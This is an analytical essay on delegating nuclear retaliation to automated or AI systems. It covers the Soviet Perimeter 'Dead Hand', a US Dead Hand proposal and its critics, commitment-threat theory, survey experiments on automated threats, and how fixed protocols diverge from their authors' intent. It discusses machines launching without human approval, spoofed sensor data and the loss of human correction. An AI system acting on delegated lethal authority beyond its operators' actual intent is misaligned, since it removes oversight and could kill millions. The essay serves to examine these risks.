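# Would an AI with authority over nuclear retaliation do what its operators intended?

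## What would it mean to hand nuclear retaliation to a machine?

Nuclear retaliation is a nuclear strike that a state orders in response to a nuclear attack that has happened or that it believes is under way. States prepare for it mainly as deterrence, which means giving potential attackers a strong reason not to attack. The threat only works if an order to retaliate can still reach the missiles after the attacker has tried to stop it. States therefore maintain a chain of sensors, command posts, codes and radio links that runs from the first sign of an attack to the launch in response. People work at several points along that chain. Handing retaliation to a machine means replacing some of them, and the consequences depend heavily on which ones are replaced.

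### From the sensor to the silo

According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, US nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. The command chain starts with satellites that pick up infrared signals from missile launches, and with ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. The United States looks for confirmation from two types of sensor that rely on different physical principles, to keep a false alarm from driving a decision.

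Next, officers assess the warning data among themselves in the first of a series of conference calls. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, the president, the secretary of defense and the senior commanders join the later calls. The president, who alone has the authority to order a strike, proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him and chooses from a set of prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews in silos and submarines and at bomber bases check that the message is authentic. Two people must act together at the critical steps, and no single person knows enough to complete them alone. Commanders can still recall a bomber after it takes off, but nobody can disable a land-based ballistic missile in flight.

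Machines already do much of the work of detecting an attack and launching missiles. Software helps to separate real launches from decoys and atmospheric effects. Soviet engineers automated more, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces. If the early-warning system registered enough signs of an attack, the alarm might go straight to the top command without an officer confirming it. Missiles in silos could fire on a radio signal without any action by their local crews.

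That leaves the middle of the chain, where someone judges whether the evidence amounts to an attack and decides whether and how to respond. A machine with authority over retaliation would make those decisions instead.

### Before or after the warheads land

The judgment such a machine would have to make depends on when it is supposed to retaliate. Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to wait for nuclear explosions on one's own soil, which are much harder to mistake for something else.

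Soviet planners took this difference seriously. Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov separated launch on warning from two slower kinds of retaliation. In a launch from under attack, some warheads have already exploded, which confirms that the attack is real. In retaliation after a "ride-out", the country absorbs the attack and then strikes back with whatever survives. Khromov considered the ride-out the primary Soviet option, partly because it gave leaders more time. By his account, the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. The notes commented on the 2001 book, which had presented launch on warning as a main Soviet option. Podvig has since sided with Khromov.

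*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs a procedure that fits this preference for waiting. An alarm led to a conference call among the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but did not order one. The General Staff, the top military body, then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear detonations. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they could still decide not to. Podvig thinks they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as a probable accident and not retaliated.

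The Soviet leadership could wait because it did not need most of its missiles to survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, which would still be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Current practice is less clear. Hays describes American policy as deliberately ambiguous about whether the United States would launch on warning, launch under attack or ride out an attack before retaliating. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, which suggests launch on warning. Podvig interprets this partly as a way to keep an attacker uncertain, because the geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed.

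### Advice and authority

A machine has delegated authority over nuclear retaliation if its operators have given it permission in advance to order a strike under stated conditions without asking again. A machine can also influence the decision by giving advice, without any power to make it. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, described this advisory role to the Senate in 2025, when it said it would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out.

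In practice, the line between advising on retaliation and deciding on it can blur. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether a person could acceptably just deliver an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or whether that person must understand the data and form their own judgement. They also describe a program that has learned to spot the signs of a missile being fueled. Its designers could have it display "fueling", which is what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion that may be wrong. An officer with minutes to spare may have no way to check that conclusion. A system with no formal authority can therefore still settle much of the question by how it words its output.

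### Why a state would delegate

One reason is that leaders would have little time to decide. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and for missiles from nearby submarines at only minutes. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) concludes that leaders who mean to launch on an alert must decide within minutes. Detecting the attack, holding conference calls and transmitting the order use up part of that time, so a US president may have under ten minutes left to decide.

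The other reason is that nobody may be left to decide. An attack that kills the leadership or cuts its communications, usually called a decapitation strike, could leave a large arsenal intact with no valid order to use it. An attacker who thinks this would work is not deterred by the arsenal. By the late 1950s, in Hays's account, the United States was trying to combine "fail-safe" mechanisms, which prevent an unauthorised launch, with "fail-deadly" ones, which guarantee retaliation even after the leaders are gone. These aims conflict, because any arrangement that lets a strike go ahead without the president also makes it a little easier for a strike to happen that the president did not want.

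During the Cold War, US presidents dealt with this by delegating to people. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper essay by a Brookings specialist on nuclear command, describes American commanders who had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair presumed in 1993 that it was still in force, but he cited no documents, and his presumption is hard to reconcile with the official American position that only the president can authorise nuclear use. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which the prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost.

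Blair saw the American arrangement as a counterpart to a Soviet one that relied more on machinery and delegated less authority to commanders. Both applied under nearly the same conditions, when the leadership had gone silent and nuclear weapons had exploded on home soil.

### Perimeter

Perimeter is the Soviet, later Russian, system for ensuring retaliation if an attack destroys the leadership. It also goes by the name Dead Hand, which David Hoffman used as the title of his 2009 history of the arms race. Much of its popular reputation comes from Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for the magazine *Wired*. Put together, the published accounts give roughly this sequence:

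1. In peacetime the system is dormant. In a crisis the leadership activates it and authorises a reserve command post to order retaliation later, should certain conditions hold. Blair describes the activating message as containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors begin to watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet or Russian territory. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors.
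3. If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment tests whether the links to the General Staff still work. Depp and Scharre add a preset waiting period, during which senior commanders can still send a signal.
4. If no signal comes, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, who may be quite junior, and the normal chain of command drops out.
5. Command rockets take off. They carry radio transmitters, and for somewhere between 20 and 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes to the missile fields below. Missiles in silos can then fire even if every other line of communication is dead.

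The Soviet military rehearsed the last part of this on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed the order in flight to a ballistic missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both flights, 40 minutes apart, and at first thought they were an unremarkable test.

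Perimeter was meant to slow down the decision to launch. Depp and Scharre explain that a leader who trusts the system to retaliate after his death has less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. He can activate it and wait. If the alarm is false, there will be no explosions to detect, so the system won't launch as long as its sensors work.

Accounts differ on how much of this could happen without a person. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". RAND has described Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Podvig disagrees. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 Central Committee paper in which Oleg Belyakov, the head of its military-industry department, complained about the neglect of a proposal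 for a fully automated retaliatory strike system. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained in those terms if the Soviet Union had already built one. The 2001 chapter adds that designers at first planned an automatic mode in which, once someone had activated the system, the command rockets would take off unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The planners rejected it because people might be unable to stop the countdown once it was running.

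Some of this disagreement is about words, because a launch that needs no command from national leaders can still need an officer in a bunker, and a missile that fires without its crew can still be answering a human order from further up. There is also a real gap in the evidence. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain would still have had to assess the situation, but he also writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve command post had. That freedom matters because an officer instructed to launch as soon as the conditions held would have been doing much the same job as a relay, unlike one who could look at the evidence and refuse.

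The evidence for this is thin, and several accounts rely on the same sources. Belyakov's complaint is a written record, and the 1984 flights were visible to US intelligence. The rest comes largely from insiders. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, and also drew on other former officials and Defense Department documents, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). Podvig takes the conditions for launch partly from a book that Yarynich published in 2003. The 2001 chapter also cites Blair and Yarynich, and according to a note in it, there is "almost no information" about Russian nuclear command. Russian officials stated in 2011 that Perimeter was combat ready and in 2018 that it had improved, which is stronger evidence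 that the system exists than that any particular account of its design is correct.

### Protocols and the machines that might run them

The conditions for a Perimeter launch are an example of a protocol, a fixed set of rules that maps inputs to actions. A system's specification is the written or coded statement of what it is to do, which is distinct from what its designers wanted. According to published accounts, Perimeter's specification makes a launch depend on prior authorisation, signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of communication with the leadership. Its designers wanted it to respond to a real enemy attack, but even more, they wanted no such attack to happen. Sensors cannot register these wishes as inputs.

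The operators of such a system are the people on whose behalf it acts, namely the national leader who sets its orders and the officers who run it. They could give a protocol to either a rule-based system or a trained one. People write the decision rules for a rule-based system, so an engineer can in principle read them and find the line that leads to a launch. The electronics that Blair describes, which register a break in communications and nearby explosions and then assemble an order, are rule-based. A trained system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns its behaviour from data or rewards. Operators can give a language model a protocol as text, but no programmer has written the rules by which it turns that text into an action.

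Some American analysts have already proposed a Dead Hand for the United States, but the public record in late 2026 shows no state that has put AI directly in charge of nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command. In 2026, Depp and Scharre told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, with some work going on in the cybersecurity of command systems.

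## What does the argument that machines only follow protocol claim?

Many people's first worry about a machine with launch authority comes from films in which the machine turns on its makers. A common answer is that a real machine has no will of its own and only carries out the protocol that people gave it. The answer usually takes up a sentence or two in a discussion of something else, so its assumptions are easy to miss. In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

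1. A machine has no ambition, fear or anger, and no aims except those that people build into it.
2. Apart from breakdowns, which engineers can make rare, everything it does is therefore the carrying out of instructions that people gave it.
3. In an automated retaliation system, those instructions are a protocol that the national leader chose in advance, with advice and with the legal authority to choose it.
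4. If the conditions in the protocol come about, the system will follow it without panicking, hesitating or improvising.
5. To follow the leader's protocol is to do what the leader intended.
6. Conclusion: a machine with authority over nuclear retaliation would do what its operators intended.

The argument claims only that the machine will be faithful to the people who set it up. It doesn't assume that the machine is clever or that retaliation is a good idea. Most of the argument is reasonable for a rule-based system, because nothing in the code of such a system would let it develop goals of its own. But the argument depends mostly on the assumption that following the protocol means doing what the leader intended, which may look like a truism.

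### Lovelace's remark and what became of it

The idea that a machine does only what people order it to do is much older than nuclear weapons. Ada Lovelace published it in October 1843 in her notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished. The notes accompanied her translation of an account that Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, wrote in French after Babbage lectured in Turin in 1840. In the last note, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

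Lovelace was warning readers not to expect too much of the engine, not reassuring them that it was safe. Her wording is also narrower than its later use, because what people know how to order can be quite different from what they want.

She also pointed out in her notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as they knew the series of operations. That is the main reason to build such an engine, and it means that a completely explicit order can have a result that surprises the person who gave it. She also discussed published tables of the moon's motion, in which astronomers' figures disagreed. The disagreements might come from mistakes in the mathematics, discrepancies in the observations, or both. She wrote that the engine would entirely remove the mathematical mistakes, but she made no such promise about the observations. Similarly, a retaliation system can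 apply its rule without error, but it will apply it to whatever its sensors deliver.

The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel stated the premise bluntly in the journal *Science* in 1960, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer also specified. He made an exception for occasional malfunctions.

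Samuel and the mathematician Norbert Wiener were opponents on automation, but they agreed that machines have no will of their own. Samuel (1981) quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener denied that the dangers of machines came from an independent will and called them "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel considered that conclusion still valid, though in the same comments he accused Wiener of later developing an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation. Two people could therefore accept that machines have no will and still disagree completely about how dangerous they are. The premise rules out machines rebelling, but people could still build their own mistakes into them.

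### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, rely on the premise in a proposal they made in 2019. Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, starts from what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and the article quotes a RAND engineer who puts the flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile at perhaps six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin feared that a president would soon have no time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces.

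They listed four ways out:

- build forces that can absorb a first strike and still answer it
- attack first, on intelligence that an enemy is preparing to strike
- place weapons close to adversaries, so that they face the same time pressure and come to the negotiating table
- build a command system based on AI

They wrote that they were mainly concerned about the shrinking time rather than which option the country chose, but the AI option got all the attention.

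About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described their proposal in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, in peacetime, the president would work through a comprehensive set of enemy first-strike scenarios with advisers and choose a preferred response to each. Staff would then enter those choices into the system. Lowther and McGiffin think this would be an improvement in itself, because presidents do not take part in nuclear command exercises and would otherwise face the decision for the first time during a real attack.

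The system has two modes. In manual mode, software helps process warning data faster and shows the president the option closest to what he chose beforehand, but he makes the decision. In automatic mode, the system detects the incoming weapons, matches the strike to the closest pre-selected response and authorises that response. A president in a crisis could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary he had done so.

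To guard against error, several algorithms of different design perform each function that uses AI, and they must all agree before an assessment moves forward. If they disagree, a person has to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up. They also borrow from a design for autonomous naval vessels, in which AI helps to interpret sensor data but the top-level decisions come from plans people made in advance.

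On this basis they say that their approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority. This is right in that the software can't invent a response the president never approved. But a president who has chosen a response to each scenario in advance has not decided which scenario, if any, is happening. In automatic mode the software decides that and then authorises the strike, which is delegated authority in the ordinary sense. The Air University text states this more openly, distinguishing the proposal from Perimeter on the ground that "the system itself would determine the response", using its own assessment of the threat.

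Requiring unanimity creates a related problem in automatic mode. The requirement makes sense in manual mode, where someone is there to resolve a disagreement, but automatic mode is for situations in which there may be no time to ask anyone, or nobody left to ask. Lowther and McGiffin do not say what the system does if the algorithms disagree and no one answers. Waiting would let an attacker block retaliation by confusing a single algorithm, while going ahead would mean that unanimity isn't actually required.

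### The replies

In an early response, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz raised the problem of training data. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so an algorithm that learns to recognise one must rely entirely on simulations. Paul Scharre made the same point in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), asking what training data exists for nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin partly answer this by noting that the existing warning system collects plenty of data for narrow tasks such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. That seems fair for launches, but the data doesn't help much with judging whether a set of launches is the attack in scenario A. And if several algorithms all learned about attacks from the same simulations, they could still make the same mistakes.

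Horowitz also doubted that the United States needed the system. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can retaliate later, so it can tolerate some loss of warning time. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) examined the new Russian weapons one by one and found less change than Lowther and McGiffin had. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, which gives leaders more warning. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo threatens coastal cities and ports, not a command headquarters in Nebraska. Some American missile submarines are also always at sea. For the remaining danger of decapitation, he preferred mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarine captains, or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

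O'Brien's objection to the machine itself was that its information could be unreliable. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AlphaGo Zero, the program that mastered the board game Go, mainly to say that nuclear war allows no such learning by repetition. O'Brien added that the position of every stone in Go is always known, while in a crisis an adversary has every reason to feed the sensors false data beforehand and will then destroy some of the sensors and the links between them. A system can therefore follow its rules perfectly without being able to tell whether its data are real.

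Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He conceded that AI had serious limits but did not expect all of them to last. He also thought sceptics held machines to a standard of perfection that nobody applies to people, who make mistakes from stress, bias and groupthink. He credited layers of protection, rather than faultless individuals, with preventing nuclear miscalculations and mistakes so far, and wrote that AI would need such layers too.

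The complaint about double standards is reasonable, but it changes the argument. It replaces a guarantee that machines follow their protocol with a comparison of human and machine error rates, which needs evidence about both. In his reply, Lowther also expected time pressure to turn "detect, decide, direct" into "decide, detect, direct". That order fits the proposal, because the president would decide before anyone had the facts the decision is supposed to be about.

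Official opinion opposed using AI in nuclear command and control. Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted AI almost everywhere else in the military but rejected it there, in Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). The debate was not always serious, and Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, asked for something more informed than *Terminator* GIFs.

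### Threats that nobody can call off

The fact that machines have no will also supports a different argument for automation, that a machine is useful because nobody can talk it out of retaliating.

The reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies it to automated launch. A country that carried out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed enemy would probably be ruined itself, so the enemy may not believe the threat. Schelling compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves first loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In another example, two climbers are roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might slip. Schelling called this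 a threat that leaves something to chance.

A leader can give up some control by making threats in public or by delegating launch authority to officers, but a person still has to choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that software doesn't take into account that a launch would be irrational or enormously harmful "unless it is integrated into their programming". That exception matters because a rule for holding back also gives the enemy reason to hope that the system won't fire.

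Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. His Doomsday Machine was a computer-controlled device that would wipe out humanity if its sensors reported a serious enough Soviet attack. Kahn did not recommend building it. The machine would be extremely frightening and nobody could persuade it to hold back, but a single failure would kill everyone, with no chance for a person to intervene. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a version of the machine but does not tell the Americans, so it deters nobody.

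This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that automation is acceptable because the president still controls the outcome, since automation works as a commitment because he no longer can. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal partly relies on both ideas. Their president turns on automatic mode in a crisis to impress the adversary, but he can presumably turn it off again, and the adversary may hope to frighten him into doing so. The commitment is complete only once he is dead, which is the situation a Dead Hand is meant for, but he can then no longer correct a mistake.

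### Do automated threats work on people?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain, all describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin has warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read that he has threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other AI systems will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

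In Study 1, respondents in the automated group read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for Study 2 to make the test harder, and used the milder wording again for members of Parliament. Members of the public read only one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under human control.

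| | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Reluctance to cross the line | Belief that Russia would use one by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 800 members of the public, September 2023 | about 12 points higher | higher; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | about 13 points higher |
| Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | higher | higher, but not statistically significant | higher |
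| Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant | support for crossing it about 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The public found automated threats more believable in both studies, but in Study 2 the effect on what they wanted Britain to do was too imprecise to count as a finding. MPs did not think an automated launch was any more likely, but they were less willing to risk one. The difference was only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation.

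Making the threat explicit mattered at least as much. In Study 1, 35 percent of respondents thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest." They also note that their respondents assumed the system existed and was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of this without handing over the source code. If automated threats work, every government has a reason to bluff about having such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build one.

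These results apply less to a Dead Hand than they might appear to. In the scenario, Russia is protecting a conquest. A threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe, so automation can make it more credible. Automation has less to add to a threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country, which is already much easier to believe. The experiments also measure only what people expect beforehand, not whether the machine would then do what its operators wanted. Schwartz and Horowitz even note that fear of an accidental launch might help the side making the threat, since it gives the target another reason to back down. A commitment device can therefore succeed partly because people doubt that it will work properly, so its success as a threat doesn't show that it would.

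### Three meanings of "follow"

The meaning of "follow" changes during the argument. Suppose a government adopts a protocol of ordering retaliation if two nuclear explosions occur on national territory and the leadership then stays silent for 30 minutes.

A machine can follow the protocol in the sense of executing the code its programmers wrote. But if a programmer entered the waiting period in the wrong unit, the machine could wait only 30 seconds before ordering a strike. It would then break the protocol even though its hardware worked and it executed its code exactly as written.

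Following the protocol can also mean satisfying the specification. Suppose the code is correct and the machine waits the full 30 minutes, but the two explosions came from an accident with the country's own warheads, which also cut the lines to the capital. The machine has correctly detected the explosions and the loss of contact, so it orders retaliation, as the specification requires, against a country that has done nothing.

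The government wanted to retaliate against an enemy attack, and here there was no attack. If following the protocol means serving its purpose, the machine would have had to hold fire, even though the specification required it to launch.

Lovelace's and Samuel's premise supports the claim that a machine executes its code, though Samuel had to exclude malfunctions even from that. The premise does not show that the code matches the specification, which depends on careful programming and testing. It gives even less reason to think that the specification fits the purpose in every situation that arises. A machine's lack of a will is irrelevant to both questions, because a programming mistake or a badly chosen condition can cause harm in a machine that has no will. But the conclusion that the system would do what its operators intended is a claim about purpose. The argument reaches that conclusion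 by using "follow" to mean executing the code in its early steps and fulfilling the purpose in its last one.

The best candidate for filling this gap is Lowther and McGiffin's peacetime conference, because it gives a positive reason to think the protocol will match what the president wants. The president chose the protocol with time to think and people to question, and that choice may reflect his judgement better than one he makes in six minutes on the way to a bunker. This is a serious point, but it concerns the quality of the preparation rather than the nature of machines, and it would apply equally to a sealed letter that a submarine captain opens after losing contact with the capital. It also depends on the president having considered something close enough to what actually happens, because a system that looks for the closest match will find one even when nothing fits.

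Another reply is that the system's purpose is rigid execution. If a threat deters only because nothing can stop it, a leader who sets up the system wants it to fire whenever the specified conditions hold, and wants nothing more from it. That may well be what he wants while the threat is working. It is much less clear that he would want a strike after an accident at one of his own depots, when there was no attacker to deter, or that he would still want the full response after deterrence had failed.

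### The same premise as a warning

Critics of automation usually accept that machines follow instructions, and many object to automation for that reason. Field recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged that his computer's report of incoming American missiles was false. Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, had two fears about a more automated system. One was that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, might keep a future Petrov from using his judgement. The other was "that there is no Petrov". A machine that can only follow its protocol cannot decide that the protocol should not apply in a particular case.

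Designers can write exceptions into the rules. They might tell the system to ignore a warning of only a handful of missiles, since hardly anyone would start a nuclear war with so few. But the machine would still be following a protocol, and the exceptions would cover only errors that somebody had foreseen. To set aside an instruction for a reason nobody foresaw, it would need some discretion over its orders. A defender who grants it that discretion can no longer say that it only follows protocol, or promise an enemy that nothing will stop the launch.

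## What does an order to retaliate intend beyond its wording?

Armies have to decide how much discretion to give soldiers whose commanding officer may not be able to reach them later. For example, a captain might be ordered to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross a river, and the enemy might then start wading across two miles upstream. If he stays at the bridge, he obeys the order as worded, but the enemy still crosses.

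Much of the English-speaking military world has adopted a German answer to this problem, called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* traces its first written form to 1858, when Helmuth von Moltke, then acting head of the Prussian General Staff, watched the annual war games and was appalled by the amount of paperwork and the detail of the orders. He wanted an order to contain only what the subordinate could not work out for himself.

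The US Army's version is called mission command, and its manual is ADP 6-0, *Mission Command* (2012, replaced by a new edition in 2019). Along with the task, a commander gives subordinates a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce, called the commander's intent. Subordinates fall back on it when the task no longer makes sense. According to the manual's text as reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, the enemy may behave unexpectedly, a route may become impassable, or units may use up supplies faster than planned. The people on the spot will often understand these changes better than headquarters does.

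Armies differ on how far a subordinate may depart from an order. According to The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business*, Australian officers choose their own methods but must still follow lawful orders, while the German tradition allows officers to change or ignore an order. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Auftragstaktik Mission Command* warns that writers on the subject rely heavily on assumption, so it is safer to treat the German tradition as an ideal than as a record of how German officers behaved.

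Missile crews work under almost the opposite arrangement. Once they have an authentic launch order, they are expected to carry it out, not to act on their own idea of the president's purpose. This is tolerable because the president is supposed to have considered that purpose just before giving the order. If a protocol gives the order instead of the president and the crews' role stays the same, nobody in the chain considers whether a launch would serve the purpose.

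### Vehicles in the park

Even a carefully worded order may leave some cases unsettled. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a law against taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly bans cars, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought every legal rule has a penumbra, because people and nature keep producing things that resemble the standard case in some ways and differ from it in others. Someone then has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies, and they can't deduce the answer by logic.

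Hart also described how a bad judge avoids the decision. The judge picks a few features of a standard case and uses them as the test for every other case. He might define a vehicle as anything that normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. That test bans an electric toy car and allows bicycles, regardless of how either affects the park. The designer of an automatic retaliation rule has to work in much the same way. He imagines a surprise attack that kills the leadership, picks the features that instruments can detect, such as explosions and silent communication lines, and uses those as the test.

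Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought that even the plain cases under Hart's rule against vehicles in the park were less plain than Hart supposed. He imagined local patriots wanting to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is clearly a vehicle, but on its pedestal it makes no noise and endangers nobody. In Fuller's view, ordinary cars look like an easy case only because any purpose the rule is likely to have would keep them out.

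His other example is a law against sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as worded, although the law was meant to stop people like the man with the blanket.

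Most legal theorists seem to side with Hart, according to a review on the law site Jotwell, although the reviewer switched to Fuller's side after reading a reassessment of the debate by Schauer (2008). Hart's side can reasonably answer that the rule bans the truck and the council should change the rule. That works for a park, where an absurd result leaves the town without a memorial for a few months, but whoever writes a retaliation order can't amend it after it has produced one.

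The two problems also need different remedies. Careful drafting can shrink Hart's penumbra by replacing vague words with precise ones. It helps much less with Fuller's truck, because everyone already agrees on what the word means.

### One order in six situations

Both problems appear in the short retaliation order "if nuclear explosions are detected and the leadership is silent, launch". The table assumes that the sensors are correct, since false alarms are a separate problem, and that the missiles are aimed at the country's main enemy.

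| Situation | What the wording requires | What the author would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| The main enemy launches a full attack and kills the leadership | Launch | A launch, at the time of signing; after the attack, much harder to say |
| One of the country's own warheads explodes by accident and cuts off the capital | Launch, if one explosion counts as "explosions" | No launch |
| Terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in the capital and kill the leadership | Launch, on the same reading | No launch, at least until someone knows who was responsible |
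| A third state attacks and kills the leadership | Launch, at the main enemy | No strike on a bystander; perhaps a strike on the attacker |
| An earthquake cuts communications | No launch, because there has been no nuclear explosion | No launch |
| The leaders agree a ceasefire after a limited nuclear exchange, but the news doesn't reach the system | Launch | No launch |

The earthquake is the only case in which the order's wording clearly matches what its author wanted. The order requires both a broken telephone line and an explosion, so a broken line alone can't start a war.

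Some of the other problems fall in Hart's penumbra, where it is unclear whether a word applies. The order refers to "explosions", and a drafter would have to decide whether one is enough. Requiring two would prevent retaliation for a single accident or terrorist bomb, but also for an enemy who destroys the capital with one warhead. Like the man with the blanket, that enemy is the reason for the rule but falls outside its wording. The word "silent" is vague too. In the ceasefire case, the leaders are talking, but not to the system. The drafter presumably meant "dead or unable to command", but a radio receiver can detect only that no signal has arrived.

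The accident, the terrorist bomb and the third state are more like Fuller's truck. In each case, a nuclear weapon has clearly exploded and the leadership has clearly gone silent, but the country that the missiles are aimed at hasn't attacked. A drafter could add "by an enemy", and "at the attacker" after "launch", but the system would then have to find out who was responsible. That may be manageable if radar tracked the missiles from their silos, but it is much harder if the bomb arrived in a van or the missile came from an unidentified submarine.

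Perimeter stays dormant outside a crisis, so an accident at such a time would not trigger it. The precaution is sensible, but it protects least when crews are moving and arming weapons, which is also when an accident seems most likely. It doesn't help in the ceasefire case, because the leadership has already had good reason to switch the system on.

### The order after deterrence has failed

A leader signs an order to retaliate in the hope that nobody will ever carry it out. If a full attack happens anyway, it's far from obvious that he would still want the order carried out, even though it was written for that case.

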